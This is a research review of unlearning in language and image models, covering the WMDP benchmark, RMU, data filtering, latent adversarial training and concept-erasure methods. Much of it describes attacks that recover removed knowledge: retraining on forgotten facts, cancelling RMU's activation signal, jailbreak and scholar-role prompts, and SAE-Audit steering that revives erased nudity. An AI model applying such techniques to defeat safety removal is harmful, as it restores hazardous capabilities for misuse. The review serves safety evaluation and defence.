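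*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced ILU, a method meant to keep material forgotten when somebody later trains the model for another purpose. On the Harry Potter part of *MUSE*, ILU and an older method, negative preference optimisation, both reduced the scores for knowledge and copying of the novels to zero. ILU held up better after fine-tuning on six other tasks, including school mathematics. But it kept less of the material it was meant to preserve, scoring 45.2, compared with 57.2 for the older method and 66.9 for the original model. The six tasks test whether a developer could undo the unlearning by accident, so they don't show what would happen if an attacker trained the model on text about Hogwarts.

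The best results against a deliberate attack are for factual topics. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested a method called JensUn on five of them, including Salem. After unlearning all five, the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten questions from two topics and tested it on questions from the other three. It answered 5% of these correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 15% after 1,000. In another test, they retrained a model on up to half of the 20 forgotten questions about Salem, and it recovered at most one of the other answers. JensUn also did little harm to the model's general usefulness.

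Removing five narrow topics is a much smaller task than removing seven novels and everything people have written about them. For fiction, the most convincing result still comes from *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, because its relearning test included a model that had never trained on the novels.

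## How hazardous knowledge is removed and how removal is measured

Researchers can safely publish test questions about Hogwarts, but a list of facts that would help somebody build a weapon is itself dangerous. To test whether hazardous knowledge has been removed from a model, they therefore use related material that is safe to publish.

### The WMDP benchmark

Much of this work relies on one set of questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

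The researchers set out the stages of an attack, then wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know at each stage. The biology questions cover topics such as past bioweapons and the reconstruction of viruses. The cybersecurity questions range from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a computer after a break-in, and more than 60% concern finding software flaws and preparing to exploit them. The chemistry questions cover obtaining, making, transporting and using dangerous compounds.

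The questions cover facts that lead up to the most dangerous ones, resemble them or form a small part of them, but leave out the most dangerous facts themselves. For example, research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a step towards developing new ones. A model that loses the knowledge covered by the questions should therefore also lose much of the most dangerous knowledge.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Experts also flagged any question they considered sensitive, and two more specialists reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The team then checked the set against US export controls, with advice from outside lawyers.

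The researchers removed 122 sensitive questions from the biology set and kept them as a private test. One model had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for questions about more dangerous facts. However, 122 questions leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and both tests are multiple choice.

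Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. The first claim assumes that the test would detect the knowledge if the model still had it. With Harry Potter, changing the type of question was enough to bring back material that had seemed forgotten.

### RMU

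The same paper introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU targets the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. It is meant to make these numbers useless when the text is hazardous and to leave them alone otherwise. Most methods tried on Harry Potter instead change which words a model predicts.

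The program first picks a random direction $u$, a vector of length 1, and keeps it for the whole of training. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations that the model in training produces for token $x$ at one chosen layer, and $h_{\theta^*}(x)$ those of a frozen copy of the original. The forget loss is the average squared distance between the activations for hazardous text and a long vector in the random direction:

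$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget set}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

Here $c$ sets the length of that vector. The retain loss is the average squared distance between the new and old activations for ordinary text:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain set}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta^*}(x) \rVert^2$$

Training minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

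Suppose the layer produced only two numbers per token, with $u$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ = 10. The target for every hazardous token is then (6, 8). A token with activations of (1, 2) has a forget loss of 5² + 6² = 61, so training pushes it strongly towards the target. If an ordinary token drifts from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2), its retain loss is only 0.01, but multiplying that by $\alpha$, which was 1,200 for one of the models, adds 12 to the total loss. If training reached the target exactly, every hazardous token would have the same activations, and the later layers couldn't distinguish one word from another.

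An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice. Further tests showed that the method worked because it made the activations larger, so Li and colleagues switched to a random direction.

The biology forget set consists of research papers the team used to write the questions, and the cybersecurity forget set consists of passages about hacking from GitHub, a site for sharing code. The retain set is Wikipedia text. The team also collected ordinary biology and computing texts to retain, but RMU worked better without them, because text so similar to the forget set could teach the model what it was supposed to forget. The team didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

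The table shows accuracy in percent before and after RMU. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Li and colleagues also adapted the gradient-ascent method that Yao and colleagues had used on the first Harry Potter novel, where it almost stopped the model from leaking text. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the biology score only to 59.5% and cut the MMLU score to 44.7%. However, the Harry Potter test measured how much text the model copied, while the biology test measured how many questions it answered correctly.

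RMU has little effect on overall MMLU accuracy, but it seriously damages accuracy on subjects related to the hazardous knowledge it removes. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions and from 65% to 45% on computer security. College biology lost only about five points. Virology is related to bioweapons roughly as Luigi is to Mario, and RMU's retain set included no virology to help preserve that knowledge.

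The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge. Probes trained on the activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts got the original Yi-34B to answer two hazardous questions within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. Two questions are too few to establish much. RMU did not withstand further training on the cybersecurity forget set, which restored the model's score on that subject. Li and colleagues point out that a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning by customers, so this weakness matters most for models that anyone can download.

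### What independent tests recovered

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, traces the gibberish to a large, fixed signal that the published Zephyr-7B model adds to its activations when a prompt is hazardous. The signal drowns out the model's other computations. When the researchers cancelled it, the model wrote coherently again and regained about 71% of the score it had lost in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. If its scores before and after RMU were the same as in the table, this would put its biology score at about 54%.

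The researchers needed the original model to find the signal, so this isn't a practical attack. It is still good evidence that much of the knowledge had survived, because they removed only one direction for each subject, and removing one direction is unlikely to supply the answers to hundreds of separate questions.

The rest of the lost score didn't come back. The researchers suggest that RMU makes neurons that used to help with hazardous subjects produce the signal instead, so the model loses their original contribution. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

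Deeb and Roger recovered more by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. They also give an exact definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If an unlearning method has really removed this fact, the finished weights should give no hint as to whether the training data said 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer in the training data, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal then means

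$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so accuracy on the untouched facts serves as an estimate.

Some WMDP questions rely on the same fact and others test skills, so Deeb and Roger filtered out both kinds for this test so that learning some answers would help less with the others. They then applied RMU and two other methods to Llama 3 8B. Retraining brought accuracy on the questions left out of retraining close to the original level. They also recovered most of the accuracy lost in the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had published.

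The recovery rate of at least 88% overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model gets 60% of the questions right and the unlearned one gets 53% after retraining. The rate is 88%, but a model that guessed every answer would get 25% right and have a rate of 42%. The unlearned model has recovered 80% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still far too much if the goal is to remove the knowledge.

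Stronger unlearning didn't stop retraining from recovering the knowledge. On a set of questions about historical dates, Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength until the model's accuracy on material it should have kept fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the dates. The model had lost its other abilities while the forgotten facts were still in its weights. Deeb and Roger also recovered the knowledge from a model that its developers had trained specifically to resist fine-tuning. With image generators, by contrast, the methods that did the most damage were among the hardest to undo.

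A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass the test without deleting anything. The test also works only for separate facts. The ability to write code, for example, can't be split into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

Later tests covered more methods. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested eight methods on three model families using only prompts. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for removable signals like the one in RMU. Cancelling them restored much of the biology score after RMU, and after RMU combined with ILU, the method that had kept Harry Potter forgotten through fine-tuning on other tasks. It restored 64% of the lost score after negative preference optimisation. The researchers could not confirm any recovery after gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on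 the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

That last result may not show successful removal, because Deeb and Roger largely reversed the effects of gradient difference and two other methods by retraining.

By August 2025, several research groups had tried to build models that resist such retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. JensUn resisted retraining for longer on Salem and other narrow topics, but virology is a much larger subject.

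### What an ignorant model would score

After RMU, the three models scored between 30.7% and 34.0% in biology. These scores would suggest almost complete forgetting only if a model that knew no biology would score about 25%, as expected from random guessing. Such a model could score much higher, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right.

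A model that had never learned the subject but could still read well might use clues like this. A score of 31% may therefore mean that the model breaks down when given text about viruses, as its gibberish suggests. Such clues also mean that Zephyr-7B's original score of 63.7% may overstate how much it had learned about the subject.

To reduce the effect of guessing, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models the answer options without the questions and dropped every question that all three got right, leaving 868 of the 1,273. They also made a version of the test that shows the model each option separately and measures the probability the model assigns to it, so the model can't compare the options' lengths or styles.

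Better still would be a competent model that had never trained on the material. The researchers made several.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all of the text and others on versions with the hazardous biology filtered out.

The filter first checks each document against a list of terms, such as "pathogen". Over 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further review. The filter removes the rest or, in a more selective version, passes them to a small language model that judges whether the content is hazardous. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

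They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. Circuit breaking produced lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, so it would have seemed the better method on that test alone. On the version without visible options, filtering worked slightly better, and the filtered models scored no higher than chance.

Further training made the difference much clearer. After circuit breaking, a model quickly regained its knowledge of hazardous biology even when it was trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same articles had no effect on the filtered models, which had no such knowledge to regain. The filtered models also held up well through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers. This attack was longer than any in the earlier studies the researchers compared, and the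 filtered models' resistance was more than ten times that of the methods applied after training.

These results may somewhat overstate how well the filter works, because the researchers drew its list of terms from the WMDP forget set, which contains the papers the test questions were based on. A filter for a subject without such a collection might miss more. The models were also small by current standards, handled only text and had no training as assistants.

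Resistance to 10,000 steps of training does not make a published model safe either. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a short round of training can usually run a longer one. They expect finding good text to train on to be harder, since WMDP, a fairly harmless substitute for such text, cost over $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and adding it to a filtered model combined the strengths of both methods. But every defence failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

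The researchers argue that such an attacker gains little from the model, because anyone who has the document can read it. This is a fair point about a single abstract, but it is weaker for a hundred technical papers that a novice can't understand. The same property could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and give approved virologists access to a database of the missing material.

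They also tried teaching the model false information about hazardous biology. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at picking up on clues in the questions.

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. But researchers testing an unlearning method can compare its results with those of filtered models, which come much closer to a true reference model than CommonCanvas does for Mario.

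### From quiz scores to laboratory work

A quiz score doesn't show how much a model helps a person. Two studies from February 2026 measured that directly and reached quite different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them near or above expert level. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, on which novices with the models did no better than those with only the internet.

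*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether language models help novices with biology tasks. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goals but gave them no protocols, and the participants had to work out which materials to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

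The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, either overall or on any single task.

The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. With only nine successes in total, the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to an increase of 2.6 times. Weaker evidence mostly favoured the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with a model succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. People with a model were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,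 with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models' mistakes are part of the explanation. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the second task. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any language model.

The trial tested mid-2025 models with beginners working alone, so it can't show how much a later model would help, or how much the same models would help an experienced biologist. Li and colleagues had already defended testing knowledge on similar grounds, arguing that obstacles such as obtaining equipment and materials may shrink as laboratories become more automated, which would make knowledge matter more.

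In the trial, the models seemed to help most with growing cells, a routine skill in biology. RMU is designed to preserve knowledge of this kind, and Li and colleagues give growing yeast as an example of something a model should still be able to explain. A model could therefore lose most of its WMDP score and still give a novice much of the help seen in the trial.

No participant used an unlearned model, so the trial can't settle this. A direct test would give one group the original model and another the unlearned one, then compare how many people in each group complete the work. If the true completion rates were 10% and 5%, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

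## Studies that test both kinds of content

The most direct way to find out whether results with fiction carry over to hazardous knowledge is to apply the same method to both. Several groups have done this with language models, though mainly to show that a method works on more than one subject. They report results for Harry Potter in one table and WMDP in another, often with different models and metrics. The closest equivalent for image generators is to test characters alongside nudity or violence.

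### Training under attack

A model that only avoids the word "Hogwarts" may produce it again after a small change to its activations. Latent adversarial training makes such changes during training, so the model has to learn to leave the word out despite them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) added this technique to existing unlearning methods in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

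Split the network into an early part $f$, which turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns the activations into text. At each step, the training program looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes some unwanted text $\tilde{y}$ most likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le r} L\left(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\right)$$

It then keeps that change in place and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make acceptable text $y$ more likely:

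$$\min_\theta L\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\, y\right)$$

The limit $r$ matters because a large enough change could make the model produce almost anything.

For Harry Potter, the researchers used Llama-2-7B and a version of Eldan and Russinovich's method that also trains the model to do badly on the original text of the novels. They measured Familiarity under four kinds of prompt:

| | Original model | Unlearned | Unlearned, with latent adversarial training |
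|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish | 0.683 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.463 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| Summary of the series in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Text from the novels in the prompt | 0.705 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.467 | 0.456 | 0.439 |

For the hazardous subjects, they used Zephyr-7B and added latent adversarial training to gradient ascent and to RMU, which lowered the WMDP scores in both cases. They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining each model on just two examples from the forget set, for up to 20 steps. After gradient ascent, retraining raised biology accuracy to 63.0% without latent adversarial training, slightly above the original model's 62.5%, and to 55.4% with it. After RMU, the figures were 50.3% without it and 43.0% with it. Across both subjects and both methods, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original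 model without latent adversarial training and 59.9% with it.

These figures slightly overstate the attack's success, because Sheshadri and colleagues report the best of three checkpoints. But two examples can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the model.

Latent adversarial training therefore helped with both fiction and hazardous subjects. The Harry Potter results look much better, but the researchers tested those models only with prompts. They retrained only the models that had unlearned hazardous subjects, so the study can't show whether knowledge of Harry Potter would have come back as easily.

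### Textbooks as forget sets

For Harry Potter, a developer can use the novels as the forget set, but experts had to choose the texts for WMDP. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write the forget set, given only the name of a subject.

The program first requests ten subfields. For each subfield, it requests 20 topics at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800. It then requests five short textbook chapters on every topic, splits the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

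The researchers tried these textbooks on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with three unlearning methods. One was RMU, and another was representation rerouting (RR), the technique behind circuit breaking. The third was ELM (erasure of language memory), whose developers include two of the people behind ESD. They combined forgetting and side effects in one score:

$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

Here $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the target subject, and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests. If accuracy on Harry Potter questions falls from 70% to 28%, $S_f$ is −60. If the general scores fall by 4%, $U$ is 30 − 2 = 28. The table compares the textbooks with the usual texts, which are excerpts from the novels for Harry Potter and the WMDP forget sets for the other two subjects:

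| Model and method | Harry Potter, novels | Harry Potter, textbook | Biology, WMDP texts | Biology, textbook | Cybersecurity, WMDP texts | Cybersecurity, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 13.6 | 31.6 | 24.5 | 22.4 | 19.7 | 19.5 |
| Mistral, RR | 31.2 | 32.6 | 29.4 | 21.5 | 2.0 | 20.3 |
| Mistral, ELM | 7.8 | 22.9 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 8.7 | 31.5 | 28.4 | 15.5 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
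| Llama 3, RR | 29.4 | 33.4 | 26.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3, ELM | 5.0 | 16.3 | 7.4 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 9.8 |

The textbook did better than the novels in all six comparisons, but better than the WMDP texts in only three of twelve. Someone who had tested the idea only on Harry Potter would have expected much better results on hazardous subjects.

A likely reason is that the test covers facts about the novels, which appear more directly in a textbook than in a story. The WMDP biology texts are already factual, and they include the papers that the question writers used. Variety in the textbook also mattered more for Harry Potter and biology than for cybersecurity. When the program skipped the subfields, levels and topics and requested chapters straight away, the average score fell by 6.4 points for Harry Potter, 3.7 for biology and 0.4 for cybersecurity.

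With the textbooks, every method scored higher on Harry Potter than on either hazardous subject. This may be due to the choice of general tests rather than fiction being easier to remove cleanly. One of those tests, MMLU, includes virology and computer security, so removing a hazardous subject directly lowers the general score. None of the tests focuses on English mythology or other fantasy novels, where the side effects of removing Harry Potter would be more likely to appear.

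Some of the published accuracies don't match the combined scores. For RMU on Mistral with the novels, the accuracies imply a combined score of about 30, not 13.6. That would still be slightly below the textbook's score and wouldn't change the order of the three methods.

### CALIBURN

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on words the model already finds unlikely, which does a lot of damage for little forgetting. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, multiply the push on each token by a weight that depends on the token's current probability $p$:

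$$w = \frac{\beta\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 2$, the weight is almost 2 for a token with a probability of 0.99, 1 for a token at 0.5 and about 0.0002 for a token at 0.01. The weight raises gradient ascent's push on the logit from 0.01 to 0.02 for the most likely of these tokens, and cuts the push from 0.99 to about 0.0002 for the least likely. The bigger change is that training almost stops pushing on words that the model no longer predicts, although Yang and colleagues emphasise the stronger push on confident predictions.

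For Harry Potter, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on the novels and tested it with 500 questions about them. After unlearning, its knowledge score fell from 40.0 to 2.3 and its MMLU accuracy fell from 60.5% to 52.2%. For the hazardous subjects, they used Zephyr-7B, which had an MMLU accuracy of 58.1% before unlearning. Unlearning biology lowered accuracy in that subject from 63.7% to 28.4% and MMLU accuracy to 51.4%. Unlearning cybersecurity lowered accuracy in that subject from 44.0% to 28.7% and MMLU accuracy to 53.0%.

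None of these runs used a retain set. RMU, which does, gave a better balance on both hazardous subjects. After RMU, accuracy was 31.9% on biology and 57.2% on MMLU. The paper gives no result for RMU on Harry Potter.

Adding a retain set to CALIBURN reduced the Harry Potter score to exactly zero and kept MMLU at 59.5%. The Harry Potter score counts the words an answer shares with the correct one, so a fluent model that had never seen the novels should still score slightly above zero by chance. A zero may mean the model has stopped giving normal answers to such questions.

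The researchers also prompted the model to play a literary scholar and answer directly. The CALIBURN model still scored zero. A competing method, WGA, had lowered the score to 13.3, but the scholar prompt raised it to 37.6, close to the original model's 40.6 with the same prompt. The researchers didn't run this attack on the hazardous subjects.

### How the methods rank on each subject

If characters and fiction are a good guide, the methods that work best on them should also work best on hazardous subjects. None of the three papers checks this, so the comparison below is a new calculation from their published scores.

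In the textbook study, RR did best on Harry Potter, followed by RMU and ELM, with both models and both kinds of forget set. The order was the same in five of the eight comparisons on hazardous subjects. In two of the other three, only RR and RMU swapped places. In the third, RR came last because using it with the WMDP cybersecurity texts ruined Mistral's ability to do school mathematics.

Five out of eight is better than chance, since two random rankings of three methods would match only one time in six. But the eight comparisons share the same models and methods, so they are far from independent. ELM also came last in most of them, so much of the agreement comes from one weak method.

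*CALIBURN* allows a comparison of nine methods. Yang and colleagues score each one by adding the change in MMLU to the fall in the target score, both in points. The numbers in brackets are ranks:

| Method | Harry Potter | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBURN | 29.4 (1) | 28.6 (1) | 10.2 (1) |
| WGA | 27.9 (2) | 4.3 (6) | 1.1 (7) |
| SimNPO | 24.5 (3) | 25.9 (2) | 5.9 (3) |
| FLAT | 24.2 (4) | 7.2 (4) | −15.4 (9) |
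| SatImp | 21.4 (5) | 7.6 (3) | 9.1 (2) |
| Negative preference optimisation | 9.1 (6) | −0.2 (9) | 4.4 (5) |
| The same, with a retain set | 5.4 (7) | 0.1 (8) | 3.4 (6) |
| Gradient ascent | 4.4 (8) | 6.2 (5) | 0.9 (8) |
| The same, with a retain set | 1.4 (9) | 0.1 (7) | 5.4 (4) |

(WGA and SatImp also weight individual tokens, SimNPO is a simpler form of negative preference optimisation, and FLAT trains on pairs of unwanted and acceptable answers. The paper prints −5.6 for gradient ascent on Harry Potter, but its own figures add up to 4.4. The score for SimNPO needed a smaller correction.)

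Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. If $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

For Harry Potter and biology, the squared rank differences add up to 44, so $\rho$ = 1 − 264/720 = 0.63. The correlation is 0.28 for Harry Potter and cybersecurity, and 0.45 for biology and cybersecurity. The Harry Potter ranking therefore predicts the biology ranking better than the cybersecurity ranking does. But with only nine methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and all three are lower than that.

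The scoring formula also affects the ranking. A model that has lost all its knowledge and guesses at random would score about 4.5 for Harry Potter and 5.6 for biology, but −14 for cybersecurity, because the original model had less cybersecurity knowledge to remove. This explains why FLAT ranks last. It reduced MMLU accuracy to about the level of guessing for both hazardous subjects, but only the cybersecurity score reflects how severe that loss is.

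The choice of model may affect a method's rank as much as the subject does. When Yang and colleagues repeated the Harry Potter test on Qwen2.5-7B with five of the methods, SatImp rose from fourth of the five to first, and the correlation between the two Harry Potter rankings was only 0.2. Since the main Harry Potter and WMDP tests also used different models, a method's change of rank between them may have little to do with the subject.

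Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent adversarial training with different methods for Harry Potter and WMDP, so their results can't be used in this comparison. All the scores here come from models that weren't retrained before testing, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show whether the same methods prevent retraining from recovering both kinds of content.

### Reviving characters and nudity in the same way

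*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) uses one recovery attack to test the erasure of everyday objects, art styles, copyrighted designs and nudity from image generators. The attack, SAE-Audit, finds what erasure has weakened inside a model and restores some of it from the original model.

The attack uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The researchers train it only on the original model. They then give the original and edited models pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as Pikachu sitting on a desk and a yellow cartoon bear sitting on the same desk. For each feature, they calculate how much stronger it is on average with Pikachu than with the bear. Call this difference $\mu_N$ in the original model and $\mu_E$ in the edited one. The feature's score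 is

$$V = \frac{|\mu_N|}{s}\,(1 - R), \qquad R = \frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N}$$

where $s$ is how much the original difference varies between prompts, and the program limits $R$ to between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature is 2.0 stronger with Pikachu in the original model, with $s$ = 0.5, but only 0.2 stronger after erasure. Then $R$ is 0.1 and the score is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. A feature that erasure leaves unchanged scores zero.

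The program takes the ten highest-scoring features at each of three places in the network and combines them into a direction $v$, using the original model's values. It adds this direction to the edited model's activations $h$ at every step of drawing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction is the same for every prompt, and neither the prompt nor the weights change. The researchers tried seven values of the strength $\alpha$ and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of scenes. As a control, they applied the same strengths to randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test.

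They tested 13 concepts and six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which makes 78 combinations. They left out 11 of these because too few prompts qualified, mainly because the edited model was still drawing the target without any attack. The table shows how often a detector found the target, in percent, for the copyrighted designs and nudity:

| Target | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
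|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | 9 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 6 | 25 |
| ASICS logo | 9 | 0 | 27 | – | 0 | 3 |
| Spider-Man | 24 | 4 | 55 | – | 3 | 33 |
| Stormtrooper | 78 | 50 | 35 | – | 31 | – |
| Nudity | 71 | 48 | 59 | 74 | 77 | – |

Nudity met the standard for recovery in all five cases, and objects such as cats and bicycles met it in 21 of 23. The copyrighted designs met it in 9 of 20. Four of those nine were Stormtrooper, the white-armoured soldier from *Star Wars*, which came back after all four methods tested on it, and three were Spider-Man. Pikachu came back only after SDErasure, and those pictures tended to lose the scene described in the prompt.

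Results vary more between characters than this summary suggests. Averaged over the four methods with results for all five targets, the rate is 64% for nudity, 49% for Stormtrooper, 22% for Spider-Man, 9% for the ASICS logo and 5% for Pikachu. Stormtrooper's rate is much closer to nudity's than to Pikachu's, so a developer who tested only one character could reach very different conclusions depending on which one they chose.

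The methods also rank differently on characters and on nudity. With MACE, Spider-Man reappeared in only 3% of pictures. MACE had the lowest rate for Stormtrooper but the highest for nudity. Each figure is based on 17 to 33 test pictures, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. Still, nothing in the table suggests that a method's result on characters predicts its result on nudity.

### What the attack can and can't show

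The researchers used two rules for choosing where in the network to add the direction, and the table shows the better result for each combination. With the rule that did worse on nudity, the rates were between 8% and 55%, and Stormtrooper met the standard only after ESD-x. The researchers describe these results as exploratory because they made some of their choices after seeing results on the test scenes.

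They also ran two new tests with settings fixed in advance, neither of which involved a character or nudity. The first used cats erased from Stable Diffusion with UCE. The attack brought cats back in 7 of 48 pictures (about 15%), compared with 76% in the main results. Random features brought back none. The second used a dog breed, the English springer, erased from a version of FLUX with another method. The detector found the breed in 11 of 48 pictures with the attack and 8 of 48 with random features. If the rates for nudity and Stormtrooper fell as sharply in a new test as the rate for cats did, both would probably miss the 20-point margin.

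The gap between nudity and copyrighted designs also depends on how the attack chooses its features, so nudity is not simply easier to revive. At the places that gave the higher rates for nudity, SAE-Audit averaged 66% for nudity and 17% for copyrighted designs. A different selection method, adapted from SAeUron, averaged 21% for nudity and 20% for the designs.

Part of the gap may come from the detectors. The nudity detector looks for exposed body parts, and one may be enough. The Pikachu detector has to distinguish him from similar figures, so a yellow blob with the right texture might not count. Shi and colleagues give examples of detectors accepting fragments, such as cat fur without a cat.

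A successful attack doesn't prove that the edited model kept the concept. The added direction carries information from the original model and can make the target appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so the edited model may be building the target from what the attack supplies rather than from knowledge it kept.

A failed attack proves even less. Shi and colleagues warn that a failed attack tests only the directions, places and strengths they tried, and they note that other attacks recovered some concepts that theirs did not. UCE's 0% for Pikachu therefore doesn't mean that UCE removed the character.

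### Broad and narrow concepts

Characters may behave differently from nudity or violence because they are narrower concepts. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that existing methods work on narrow concepts such as Pikachu but miss parts of broad ones. Violence, for example, includes bloodshed, gunfights and riots, and a method may remove bloodshed but not riots.

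Their own method represents a concept by several vectors, called prototypes. They generate pairs of pictures from prompts with and without the concept, convert the pictures to vectors with an image encoder, and subtract one vector in each pair from the other. A clustering program groups these differences, and the centre of each group becomes a prototype. For violence, one group might correspond to weapons and another to crowds. They then train a text vector $p$ to match each prototype.

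When a user enters a prompt $c$, the program finds the closest prototype and, if it is close enough, steers the picture away from it:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\right] - b\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

The last term works much like a negative prompt, and $b$ sets its strength. The weights stay the same, so this is suppression.

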